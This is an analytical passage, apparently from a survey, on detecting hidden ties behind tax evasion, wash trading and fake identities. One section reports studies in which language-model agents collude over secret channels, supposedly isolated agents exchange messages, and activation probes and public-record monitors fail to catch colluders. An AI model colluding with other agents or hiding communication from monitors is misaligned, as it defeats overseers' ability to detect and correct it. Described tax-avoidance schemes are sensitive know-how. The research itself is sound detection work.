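Sileno and colleagues did not test their rules on any dataset. In their 2017 article, they only suggest trying such rules on data like the Panama Papers, a large leak of files about offshore companies. Garcia Alvarado and Mandel have since analysed that leak in *The network structure of global tax evasion* (2021). They treat offshore entities as links between jurisdictions and find a network with a core and a periphery. This helps explain how offshore business connects countries, but they don't test whether a particular seller and buyer share an interest.

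The evidence on finding such ties therefore comes from researchers who work on the same part of the problem under other names. Some look for affiliated companies in tax records, some for trading accounts with one owner, and some for collusion among AI agents. None of their systems uses an agent-role model, so their results are relevant only to the relatedness condition and don't test the rest of the method.

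### Companies with a common interest

In *Mining Suspicious Tax Evasion Groups in Big Data*, Tian, Lan and colleagues (2016) describe a pattern that classic tax evasion cases share. Two companies trade with each other, and a chain of relationships leads from each company back to the same source. For example, one investor might control the seller directly and the buyer through a relative. Their program combines business dealings and social relationships into one network and searches it for this pattern. In terms of the ring rule, the pattern is a ring of one sale between related companies. They report that the method made detection much more efficient in an experiment on real data and a simulated network, but this doesn't show how many of the groups it found were really evading tax.

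Later systems learned the shapes from examples. *ATTENet* describes a detector that divides a taxpayer network into groups, turns each group's structure into a list of numbers and classifies the list with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A tax official would not recognise any meaning in the numbers, so she would struggle to tell a company why it was under suspicion.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TED*, compare detecting tax evaders from single records with detecting them from links. Two Chinese tax bureaus supplied the two datasets, T20H and T15S. T20H is a network of 112,015 companies, people, goods and events, with six kinds of link. T15S has 132,522 entries, but only two kinds of entry and two kinds of link. Human labellers had marked 2,168 companies in T20H and 2,586 in T15S as evaders or normal.

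With help from experienced tax officers, Xu and colleagues designed five patterns of dealing between related parties. In the simplest, two companies trade with each other and one person has invested in both. The other four put a further company, person or type of goods into the chain. Their program, TED, uses the patterns in four steps:

1. It finds every occurrence of the five patterns around a company.
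2. It combines the features of everyone and everything in each occurrence.
3. It learns how much weight to give each occurrence, and then each pattern.
4. It estimates from the weighted result whether the company evades tax.

They measured success by accuracy and by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged companies that are evaders, and recall (*R*) is the share of evaders that the program flags. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when *P* and *R* are both high.

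One of the rival methods was PUNE, which *A Tax Evasion Detection Method Based on Positive and Unlabeled Learning* proposed for datasets with a few known evaders and many unclassified companies. The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over five runs, for different shares of evaders among the training examples.

| Method | What it uses | T20H, 40% evaders | T15S, 50% evaders | T15S, 10% evaders |
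|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEDM-PU | Each company's own features | 79.9 | 79.5 | 28.2 |
| GCN, a general neural network for graphs | Features and links between companies | 78.4 | 70.0 | 16.3 |
| PUNE | Features and links between companies | 89.1 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| TED | Features and the five patterns | 93.8 | 93.4 | 76.4 |

Using every link between companies did not always help. In the middle column, both methods that did so performed worse than the single-record method, which ignores links. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise, because most business relationships have nothing to do with evasion. TED follows only the links that fit a pattern, and it beat the single-record method by 14 points in each of the first two columns and by 48 points in the last.

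This is good evidence that knowing how schemes work helps a monitor choose which ties to follow. But HAN, a general method for networks with several kinds of entry, also scored well, reaching 91.8 on T20H in the 40% test, two points behind TED. The most useful patterns also differed between the two datasets, which come from different cities. The pattern of a single investor behind two trading companies contributed a lot in T20H, while in T15S the loss of two other patterns lowered the score most. A tax office therefore can't assume that another city's list of ties will suit its own taxpayers.

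Xu and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, but an F1 of 93.4 means each must be at least about 88%, the value one would have if the other were perfect. Precision also depends on how common evaders are. About half of the test companies in T15S must have been evaders, because some methods labelled most companies as honest and were right only about half the time.

The share of evaders is presumably much lower among ordinary taxpayers. Suppose a program finds 93% of evaders and wrongly flags 7% of honest companies, which would roughly match TED's scores on an evenly split test. If 100 of 10,000 companies evade tax, the program flags 93 of them along with 693 honest ones. Its precision is then 12%, compared with 93% on the evenly split test.

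The scores also depend on how the evaders were identified. Suppose officials have found 40 of a city's 100 evaders and a program flags 36 of those 40. Its measured recall is 90%. But if it misses the other 60, perhaps because they use a scheme officials never look for, its true recall is 36%. *A Survey of Tax Risk Detection Using Data Mining Techniques* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the reliance on labelled data among the field's open problems.

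*Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) handles this uncertainty by sorting taxpayers into confirmed evaders, alleged evaders and everyone else, and it links them through their electronic invoices. Invoices between confirmed evaders fall more often within a range of high amounts, so the researchers kept only invoices in that range before studying the network. Like Sileno and colleagues, they apply a quick filter before a closer search. The filter is based on evaders the authorities had already caught, and it would remove a scheme that used many small invoices.

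### Accounts with one owner

In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) quotes a definition from European securities regulators that covers arranged trades in which neither benefit nor risk changes hands, and trades in which they move only between parties acting together. Like a swap, wash trading defeats the arm's length principle.

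Much of the research is on cryptocurrencies, because a public blockchain records every transaction. A monitor there sees far more than a tax office does, but the accounts have no names attached.

*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) looks for wash trading in meme coins, which are cryptocurrency tokens based on jokes and internet fads. A first pass over price and volume data flagged 3,264 potential instances across 377 tokens. The researchers then collected individual transactions and looked for traders who had bought and sold almost identical amounts of a token on the same day, tokens where nearly all the volume came from one set of accounts that both bought and sold, and traders who appeared in every suspicious episode of a token. Without independent knowledge of who owned the accounts, nobody can calculate what share of the 3,264 flags was correct.

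A trader who buys through one account and sells through another escapes the test of matching amounts unless the monitor can connect the accounts. One way to connect them is to look for loops of sales. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) does this for NFTs, unique digital tokens whose owners a monitor can follow from sale to sale. Its algorithm builds a graph of accounts and transactions and finds groups in which a chain of sales leads from each account to every other. Within these groups, it examines how balances drift and searches for suspicious relationships among two or three accounts. The user sets three thresholds that control the algorithm's sensitivity, and so must balance missed schemes against false alarms, as a tax office does with a price filter.

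*Beyond the Surface* (2023) looks for ties outside the sales. It treats certain transfers in a token's history as signs of a common owner or a private agreement and groups the accounts into clusters. It then merges clusters using a separate network of links between accounts, and flags a sale if the seller and buyer are in the same cluster. Sileno and colleagues' rule for a hidden payment has almost the same form, but it uses a family or company instead of a cluster and also requires a low price.

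Merging clusters multiplies mistakes, because a single wrong link between two clusters of 50 accounts creates 2,500 false pairs. The relatedness condition carries a similar risk if an office treats two people as related because both have ties to a third. A man may share an interest with his sister, and she may share one with her business partner, even though the two men have never met.

Reliable knowledge of who controlled the accounts is rare. *Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading* (2024) gets it from documented cases in which an outside firm controlled a set of wallets and generated activity through offsetting purchases and sales. The paper argues that trading patterns can be consistent with wash trading but can't conclusively prove that particular trades were wash trades or identify who controlled the accounts.

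In the documented cases, control and interest also lay with different parties. The firm controlled the wallets but traded towards an objective that a client had set. A monitor that correctly traced every wallet to the firm would still have to find the client. Similarly, a tax office might discover that one adviser arranged both halves of a swap for X and Y, but he may not have owned a share in either house.

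A regulator can estimate how much wash trading occurs without linking any accounts. *Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading* cites an estimate, based on abnormalities in trading records, that wash trading made up on average more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. One test in this line of work uses Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. A tax office could likewise use an excess of low prices to estimate how much tax it loses, but it would still not know which owners to bill.

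### How each source of ties fails

A tax office or marketplace can find ties in several kinds of record. A register of company owners is direct evidence of a shared financial interest, and Xu and colleagues used investments of this sort. But a register contains only the owners that people declare, so it doesn't show X's interest when a friend holds shares on X's behalf. It can also link two companies that have little to do with each other, because a large pension fund owns a small part of both.

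Family records identify people who may well accept a loss for each other's benefit. They miss unmarried partners and often relatives abroad, and they include brothers who haven't spoken to each other for years.

An online marketplace may have neither kind of record, so it compares the devices, addresses or payment cards behind its accounts. Two seller accounts used from one computer may belong to one person, two flatmates or two clients of one accountant. If an accountant files declarations for 200 clients from her office computer, it links 19,900 pairs of people. Someone with two phones and two bank cards may leave no link between their accounts.

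A monitor that doesn't know who owns the accounts can look for ones that repeatedly act at the same moment. This works on any record with accurate times, but accounts with different owners also act together when their traders read the same news or their programs run the same software. The method would be of little use to a tax office examining house sales, which take months.

Combining sources of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. A married couple may share a surname, an address, a computer and a bank account, all because they are married. A program that treated these matches as four independent pieces of evidence would be much too confident that the couple had coordinated a sale.

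### Counting identities without a trusted issuer

A monitor can also be wrong about how many participants there are. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur asked whether members of a network who know each other only through messages could tell if two identities belonged to different participants.

One possible test is to give every identity a computing task that an ordinary machine can only just finish in time. Someone whose machine is ten times as powerful can pass as ten members. If the identities are tested at different times, one machine can pass as any number of members by doing the tasks one after another. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones fails once enough false members have got in, because they can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic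 assumptions about the members' resources and coordination.

A marketplace that lets anyone open an account therefore can't treat five bidders as proof of competition, or ten good reviews as ten satisfied customers. Financial markets have the same problem. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* reports that a trader can create many accounts and carry out wash trades without arousing suspicion.

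A tax office is better placed because the state issues identities to people. The father and daughter in the disguised swap have papers proving that they are two people, but not that they have separate interests. Company registers give even less assurance, because one person can found several companies, each a genuine legal entity with its own number.

### Collusion among language-model agents

An operator can start many agents from one language model and give each a different name and role. Copies of a model may behave alike without agreeing on anything, so synchronised behaviour is even weaker evidence of coordination than it is among human traders. Researchers have instead set up groups of agents where they know or control which ones have a chance to collude.

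In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited 19 models in cooperative tasks. Their new test environments include allocating software tickets and transferring hospital patients. They define collusion by the damage it does to the group's goal. Let *F* be the score that the whole group should maximise, *x*\* the outcome of normal cooperation, and *x* the outcome when at least two agents coordinate their choices and the rest behave as usual. The coordinating agents are Δ-collusive if *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*) ≥ Δ.

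In the swap, *F* would be the tax collected. The swap reduces *F* by €600,000, so X and Y count as collusive for any Δ up to that amount. But the office would lose the same sum if two unconnected owners each undervalued their house by half. The formula measures only damage, so a monitor needs other evidence to establish that anyone coordinated.

Nakamura and colleagues get that evidence by having a language model judge the agents' conversations. In one experiment, they gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and most models showed some tendency to collude. Elsewhere, agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose actions that weren't collusive, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm.

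In these experiments the auditors decided which agents shared a channel, so they already knew which ones were linked. Operators may not know this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages with one another.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) test whether a monitor can find the colluders. They cite work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked one model instance at a time missed an attack split across several, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. Role-based checking has the same weakness when it examines one seller at a time.

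Their main benchmark has 2,500 simulated committee discussions. Three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options. The evidence favours one option, and a hidden subset of the agents may have private instructions to push through the other. If the subset has two or more members, they also share a private channel. The monitor sees each agent's public messages and its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. A small classifier called a probe uses the activations to score how likely the agent is to be colluding.

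Earlier researchers had reported almost perfect results with such probes, but in their tests every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. The probes could therefore have been detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. Similarly, if a tax office obtained the mailing list of an adviser who sells swaps, the list would identify everyone who had heard of the scheme, including those who rejected it.

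Mohsin and Rahman measure how well a probe separates colluders from others by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One published probe had an AUROC of 0.46 when tested on colluders and refusers. A rebuilt version of another published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. They then trained a probe with refusers among the negative examples, and its AUROC was 1.00. When they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the AUROC fell to 0.61, so the probe had relied mostly on the instruction.

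Testing after the vote also inflated earlier results. A simple rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 at that point, but it could detect nothing before the vote. This is like a tax office testing its detector only on swaps whose second sale is already on file.

To separate the decision from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. They also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without mentioning it in any prompt, and their probes identified those agents with a score of 0.995. They caution that the probes might have detected some other effect of that training.

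A monitor usually won't know how many agents are colluding, and a group of eight has 254 possible coalitions of one to seven members. Mohsin and Rahman adapted scan statistics, a method first developed to find unusual regions on a map, to search for the subset of agents with the most unusual scores. Their method correctly identified the colluding agents before the vote. A live version caught 93% of attempts at collusion and raised false alarms in 1% of the other discussions. Both results depended mainly on detecting which agents had received the instruction to collude, and the false-alarm rate no longer held when the researchers reworded the prompts.

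The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 groups were colluding, it would catch 45 of them and raise 99 false alarms. An operator could use these flags to decide which groups to examine more closely, but fewer than a third of the flagged groups would be colluding.

Only someone who runs the models can see their activations. The supervisor of a marketplace where strangers' agents trade has only the public record to go on, much like a tax office. In 57% of attempts in the benchmark, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best monitor based on the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Among the same 10,000 groups, it would find 5 of the 100 that were colluding and raise 99 false alarms.

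## Schemes that are not yet in the library

Agent-role models find only schemes that are in their library or closely resemble ones that are. A tax office that relies on them can therefore miss a new scheme even if it has good records of who is related to whom. A role-based checker needs no library and reports any breach of a norm, however the parties brought it about.

Suppose the simplified market also taxes leases, at 6% of the total declared rent. X and Y each own an office building and want to use the other's for ten years. A fair rent would be €1 million a year, so the tax on each lease should be €600,000. They declare €500,000 a year instead and pay €300,000 on each lease. The rents cancel, as the prices did in the original swap, and the tax office again loses half the tax it is due.

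The checker passes both leases, because X and Y have paid 6% of the declared rent. The Prolog rules for the swap also find nothing, because they search sale declarations and there are none. An analyst could rewrite the model to cover any two reciprocal transfers at understated prices. The office would then need estimates of market rents as well as house prices, and more innocent pairs would match by accident.

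| What the parties do | Role-based check | Library with the sale swap | Library with the general swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap houses at half price | No breach | Match | Match |
| Swap leases at half rent | No breach | No match | Match, if the office can estimate rents |
| Swap leases at half rent and pay no tax on one | Breach | No match | Match, if the office can estimate rents |
| Claim a relief through a shell company, without the certificate it requires | Breach | No match | No match |

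In the last case, an official who asks about the missing certificate may uncover a scheme that no one in the office had seen before. But the checker only gives her this lead because the schemers were careless, and a better adviser would have obtained the certificate.

### Collecting known cases

Most models of wrongdoing have to come from people who have seen it, such as judges, who describe schemes in their decisions, and experienced officials, who remember the cases they handled. In *Public Agility and Change in a Network Environment*, Van Engers and Boer (2011) observe that public bodies usually have this experience and use it when they design a service. Van Engers and Boer consider it a notable weakness, however, that these bodies keep no explicit record of their theories about non-compliance. *Application of Model-Based Diagnosis to Multi-Agent Systems Representing Public Administration*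 (2012) adds that "noncompliance storylines" have no natural place in normative rules, although officials need them for monitoring and enforcement.

Van Engers and Boer want designers to use these storylines because the need to detect non-compliance affects how a service should work. In their example, an immigration office grants residence permits to people married to residents. A clerk asks for the marriage certificate and may verify it with the registry that issued it. A sham marriage passes this check because the certificate is real. The office may therefore schedule a separate inquiry, perhaps much later, to see whether the case fits the storyline of a sham marriage. Designers who know that storyline can decide in advance which information to keep for the inquiry.

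How long a model stays useful depends on how abstract it is. Van Engers and Boer describe a family of tax schemes in which a seller secretly sells to himself, and they report that the abstract scheme has survived many changes in the law. They place it in a broader class with kickbacks and extortion, where the parties also set prices that make no economic sense. The relationship between the parties and whether the price is too high or too low help an investigator identify the scheme. X and Y's leases would fit this broad description, even though no one had thought of leases when writing it.

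Turning cases into usable models is expensive. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 American tax strategies. They took 29 from a public Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list, four from court decisions, two from publicised flaws in a 2017 tax law and one from an IRS news release. None of these sources gave enough detail to carry out a strategy, since the IRS doesn't want to publish instructions. Tax lawyers had to reconstruct the steps, which took at least nine hours per strategy, or 324 hours in all. Many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

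The collection excludes schemes that depend on uncertainty about an asset's value, so it leaves out the property swap. Like any library of past cases, it can include only schemes that somebody has already noticed.

### Evolving schemes and audits together

Tax advisers change their schemes when auditors learn to detect them. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, give the example of BOSS, an American tax shelter that the authorities disallowed. Auditors changed their checks to detect it, but the new checks missed a variant called Son of BOSS. Hemberg and colleagues wrote a program, STEALTH, to anticipate such variants by evolving schemes and audit rules against each other.

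Like Boer and van Engers, they study the scheme rather than the individual taxpayer. Their test case, iBOB, uses several partnerships that serve one man's interest:

1. Mr Jones owns 99% of two partnerships, JonesCo and FamilyTrust. JonesCo owns 99% of a third, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth $200. If NewCo sold the hotel now, Jones would have a taxable gain of $79, which is his $198 share of the price minus his $119 share of the hotel's tax basis (broadly, its cost for tax purposes).
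2. FamilyTrust buys JonesCo's share of NewCo with a promissory note for $198 that Jones doesn't intend it to pay. Under an option in the tax code, FamilyTrust raises its share of the basis to $198.
3. NewCo sells the hotel for $200, and Jones's taxable gain is now zero.

STEALTH starts with a network of owners and assets, a simplified set of tax rules, a grammar that lists which parties can exchange which assets, and a list of events that auditors might look for. An audit sheet gives each event *i* a weight *a*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If event *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times in a scheme, the scheme's audit score is *s* = Σ *a*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, which Hemberg and colleagues interpret as the likelihood of an audit.

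If a scheme produces a deductible loss *d* and has an audit score *s*, its fitness is *d*(1 − *s*), and the fitness of the audit sheet is −*d*(1 − *s*). A scheme with a loss of $100 and an audit score of 0.25 therefore has a fitness of 75, which an audit sheet can reduce by putting more weight on the events in that scheme. In the main experiments, the program began with 100 schemes and 100 audit sheets. It tested each against half of the opposing group, favoured the fitter ones, and combined and altered them to make the next generation. It did this for 100 generations and repeated the process 100 times.

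When no audit sheet could detect iBOB, the program found the scheme in 34% of its runs, and the scheme took over the population once it appeared. It couldn't spread when the sheets could detect it. In a third experiment, every sheet had to ignore one kind of event, to imitate an office with limited resources. Schemes that used the events most sheets ignored then spread, the sheets slowly adapted, and another scheme exploited the events now ignored. Because Hemberg and colleagues designed this experiment to produce such cycles, it illustrates an arms race but does not measure one.

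The researchers looked for new schemes by adding more partnerships between Jones and the hotel. STEALTH found a version of iBOB that worked in the longer chain, and it correctly left out a similar sequence that saves no tax. But the researchers had predicted both sequences beforehand, so STEALTH has not yet found a scheme that experts didn't expect. They had also not compared its schemes with real tax returns, and they describe its model of tax law as very simplified.

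The grammar also limits which schemes STEALTH can generate. It includes only cash, a hotel, annuities and partnership shares, so the program cannot generate a swap of leases.

### Merging actors in a business model

A company planning a new service can look for schemes before it has any customers. In *Using Value Models for Business Risk Analysis in e-Service Networks*, Ionita, Wieringa and colleagues (2015) extended e3value, a notation for recording who exchanges what of value with whom, to analyse known telephone frauds. They later developed a tool that generates undesirable scenarios from such a model and ranks them. In *Quantitative, value-driven risk analysis of e-services*, Ionita, Wieringa and colleagues (2019) argue that the analysis should cover the whole network of businesses behind a service, because partners and customers may exploit it, legally or illegally.

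An analyst can use a value model to look for hidden groups by merging two actors and recalculating what they gain. Take the four people in the disguised swap, and suppose that buyer and seller each pay half of the tax. Compared with a sale at €10 million, each seller is €4.85 million worse off and each buyer is €5.15 million better off. The four can form two pairs in three ways:

| Pairs | Gain for each pair |
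|---|---|
| Father and daughter; director and employee | €300,000; €300,000 |
| Father and director; daughter and employee | €300,000; €300,000 |
| Father and employee; director and daughter | −€9.7 million; €10.3 million |

The top row is the swap, and the middle row is two hidden payments. The analyst has rediscovered both schemes from the prices and the tax rate, without a model of either. To choose between them, she would still need to know who is related to whom. Trying every grouping also quickly becomes unmanageable, because 20 actors can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways.

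### Searching the law for loopholes

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) used a program to explore what a set of laws allows. They tested it on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", an arrangement that multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

The program begins with an American company that owns a patent. At each step, it can set up a subsidiary, license the patent to another company for 90% of the revenue, or transfer the patent once. Prolog rules represent selected company and tax laws from several jurisdictions, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Bermuda. The program scores each plan by its profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the companies. It searches at random but favours short plans and profitable ones.

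Fratrič and colleagues then compared only the plans that served all four of the main markets. These plans earn the same $1.13 billion from customers, so their profits should be nearly equal unless the law favors some company structures. But when the researchers ranked the plans, profits fell in sharp steps. Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups.

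A second program looked for rules that described the most profitable plans. It found the core of the known scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the others. The rules had a precision of 83%. The reported F1 score of 0.743 implies a recall of 67%, which the paper prints as the specificity, apparently by mistake. A ban based on these rules would miss about a third of the plans it was meant to stop.

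The search worked because the researchers had already encoded the laws that the scheme exploits. They also assumed that one owner controlled every company, which a tax office would have to establish. Fratrič and colleagues say that translating law into code is the main bottleneck, and found that even the larger language models didn't do it well enough.

That bottleneck may be easing. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system that translated the rules behind American tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language for programs and proofs. On test returns written by accountants, covering 26 forms, it was 100% accurate, compared with 66% for the best language model tested. But preparing a tax return means applying rules to given facts, while searching for loopholes also requires knowing how people could change those facts, such as by moving a company's management to Bermuda.

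### Asking a language model for a scheme

Blair-Stanek and colleagues avoided the translation by giving language models the text of the law. For each of their 36 strategies, they gave the models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goals, and asked for a strategy. They used no separate search procedure. A tax expert gave the top grade to 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

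One of o1-preview's answers appears to be a new tax strategy. The taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a common trust fund, which makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. Other participants then put in more money, which reduces his share. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet. If each bet moves by $100 and his share falls from 90% to 10%, he has a loss of $90 and a gain of $10, although the fund has broken even. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of the strategy.

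This is stronger evidence of invention than STEALTH or the loophole search, because the researchers hadn't predicted the answer. But it is one strategy out of 72, and a human expert had to recognise that it worked.

The models were much worse at judging strategies. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy would definitely fail, then asked newer models whether the result was legally viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. All three rejected every strategy when asked the stricter question of whether it was correct, but that perfect score means little because the researchers had rewritten the faulty steps until the models rejected them.

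Suppose a generator produces 1,000 strategies and a quarter of them work, the share that got the top grade in the experiment. A judge that accepts every working strategy and a third of the others would pass 500, half of them useless. An expert would have to examine all 500 to find the 250 that work.

### What a generated scheme still needs

These programs can help a tax office think of schemes before taxpayers do. They can also help taxpayers, which is why Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave the IRS all 36 strategies but published only five. Before a sequence of transactions that saves tax can be added to the library, someone has to decide whether it defeats a rule, and the office has to know what evidence it would leave.

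The programs mostly use the size of the tax saving in place of the legal decision. Fratrič and colleagues label a plan as tax avoidance if its profit exceeds a threshold. By that test, a company that claims a generous relief exactly as Parliament intended could count as an avoider. The researchers recognise that some of their labels may be wrong, recommend restricting only the most severe cases, and leave changes to the law to human policy makers.

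American law makes the decision harder by using two standards. A taxpayer who discloses a strategy may escape penalties if it has a "reasonable basis", even if a court would reject it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many strategies have a reasonable basis but would not hold up in court. A tax office could therefore want to challenge a scheme whose users it cannot penalize.

The evidence a scheme would leave is a separate problem. STEALTH can give audit points to any event in its simulated world, including events that no real auditor could see. Hemberg and colleagues defend this as a way to study how audits would affect future schemes. But a tax office would have to apply the contrast principle to its own records before adopting such an audit sheet. For the swap of leases, this would leave only the low rents as evidence.

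A larger library also produces more false matches. If each of 100 models matched 50 innocent groups a year, the office would have up to 5,000 groups to investigate. Adding every scheme that a program can generate could make real schemes harder to find.

### Combining schemes that are already known

Sileno and colleagues suggest another way to extend the library, by using planning to combine scenarios it already contains. A planning program starts with a goal and looks for a series of steps that would reach it. Here the steps would include whole schemes and acts meant to mislead an investigator. Sileno and colleagues point out that a diagnostic system without models couldn't do this.

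Suppose X's house is worth €10 million and Y's is worth €12 million, and they sell them to each other for €5 million each. X's side gives up €5 million on one house and gains €7 million on the other. To return the €2 million difference, X's cousin sells Y's employee a €3 million flat for €1 million. Both sides now break even, and the tax office has lost €840,000.

An office that counts two sales as a swap only if their discounts are equal, to avoid accidental matches, would reject the two house sales as a match. It might dismiss the cheap flat as a mistake, because the cousin has no recorded tie to the employee. A planner that knew about swaps and hidden payments could link the three sales and direct the office to look for a payment that covers the difference between the discounts.

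Sileno and colleagues left handling schemes outside the library for future work, and nobody seems to have published a system that does this with agent-role models. Fratrič and colleagues come close, since their program assembles a complete tax scheme from smaller legal steps. But it builds from single acts rather than known schemes, and its companies never try to mislead an investigator. STEALTH's schemes adapt to audits, but only from one generation to the next, so they can't react to an inquiry already under way.

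## Innocent explanations, burden of proof and responsibility

In a wrong appraisal, the seller mistakenly sells a €500,000 house to a stranger for €200,000, with no scheme and no accomplice. Sileno and colleagues report that the tax administration ignores this plausible explanation, and they give two reasons. First, liability in these matters is strict, so a claimant has to prove only that a wrongful act occurred, not that anyone was careless or meant harm. Second, the administration can't check whether the seller believed in his price. They conclude that it can only interpret an unreasonable price as a trick by both parties to reduce their tax.

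The two reasons don't fully support that conclusion. Strict liability makes the seller's state of mind irrelevant, but it doesn't show what it was. If the office can't recognise an honest mistake by judging what he was thinking, it can't recognise a trick that way either. The reasons support only the claim that the office may collect the tax without asking why the price was low.

Even under strict liability, the seller must have broken a norm. If the law taxes the sale price, he and the buyer owed €12,000 and paid it, so they did nothing wrong. If the office held them liable anyway, it would be treating its own price filter as a norm, and an honest error would become non-compliance only because the office had defined it that way. If the law taxes market value, they owed €30,000, so the office has detected a real underpayment and can demand the other €18,000 even if they were honest.

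The trick is also a poor explanation of this sale. Giving up €300,000 to save €18,000 in tax makes sense for the seller only if he gets the money back some other way or wants the buyer to have it. The office can investigate both possibilities without knowing what anyone was thinking.

Sileno and colleagues mention a better argument for strict liability, that it encourages people to take precautions. A seller who must pay tax on the true value has a reason to find out what it is. But someone selling to a stranger already has a reason almost 17 times as strong, because if he sells for too little he loses the whole shortfall, while the tax on it is only 6%. The precaution argument applies better to the parties to a swap, who don't care what price they declare.

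An office can also record the breach and still consider an excuse. Slavkovik and colleagues propose an architecture that separates the norms from the enforcement policy, which determines the response to a breach. If the institution accepts an excuse, it classifies the violation as unintentional and usually responds more mildly, perhaps by informing the public better. Under a market-value tax, the mistaken seller might have to pay the €18,000 but no penalty.

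The institution accepts an excuse only if it finds it relevant, consistent with the recorded account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. Otherwise, if no other category fits, it classifies the case as "Direct", the category for deliberate disobedience. It does the same when a seller never answers the office's letter. The design allows for honest mistakes, but people who can't explain themselves may be treated the same as people who cheated.

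### When a missing record becomes evidence

Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats any tie it can't prove as absent. In the rules for the swap, this mostly helps the guilty, but a small change to the rules can make it hurt the innocent.

Suppose the office adds a rule that a low price is suspicious unless the file contains a survey showing serious damage. X's house has rotten foundations, but he gave the survey only to the buyer. The program finds no survey, so it treats the house as sound and reports X. The file now appears to contain evidence against him, although nobody from the office has inspected the house.

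Sileno and colleagues associate this assumption with engineering. For social systems, they recommend the kind of diagnosis usually used with an open-world assumption, which treats an unrecorded fact as unknown. However, their Prolog rules do not follow this recommendation.

An office could keep the assumption for missing tax receipts but record the condition of X's foundations as unknown until someone asks him. This takes more work, because someone has to decide, for each kind of record, whether the office would have received it if the fact were true.

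### Generating the competing explanations

Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2014), in *Implementing Explanation-Based Argumentation using Answer Set Programming*, describe a method that begins with all the possible scenarios instead of one suspicion. It has three steps:

1. **Generation:** the program combines the relevant factors in every possible way, and each combination is a scenario.
2. **Deletion:** it removes the impossible scenarios, then those that don't fit the messages it has received.
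3. **Justification:** it compares the remaining explanations, using how likely each was beforehand and how far the messages confirm it.

They test it on a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock. Jones says that a gunman had a moustache. Paul says that Jones was looking the other way, and Jacob says that Jones had a clear view. The puzzle has five yes-or-no factors: whether the gunman had a moustache, whether Jones was watching, and whether each of the three witnesses is reliable. These give 32 combinations. Jones can't be reliable about the gunman unless he was watching, which rules out eight. If whatever a reliable witness says must also be true, 10 remain.

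In some of these 10, Jones saw nothing and the gunman had a moustache anyway. Sileno and colleagues find that the messages confirm explanations with and without a moustache to the same degree, so a listener shouldn't simply believe Jones.

The method can handle the cheap house in the same way. Suppose the low price was either a mistake or a gift, and the seller and buyer are either related or not. If people make such gifts only to relatives, three scenarios are possible: a mistake between unrelated people, a mistake between relatives and a gift between relatives. If the office considers them equally likely, the probability of a mistake is two thirds. If a family register shows that the seller and buyer are related, the office can rule out the first scenario, and the probability falls to one half. Without a register, the office can't rule out any of the three, and the probability stays at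 two thirds.

The Prolog rules would report a hidden payment as soon as they found the tie. Here, the honest mistake stays on the list of explanations until some fact rules it out, so an official has to consider it before accusing anyone.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Sileno and colleagues get a neutral starting point by treating the factors as independent and giving each a probability of one half. Suppose instead that half of all cheap sales are gifts to relatives, half are mistakes, and only 1% of mistaken sellers sell to a relative. Finding a family tie then raises the probability of a gift from 50% to 99%. An office that hasn't measured how often people make such mistakes can't know whether the tie is weak evidence or nearly conclusive.

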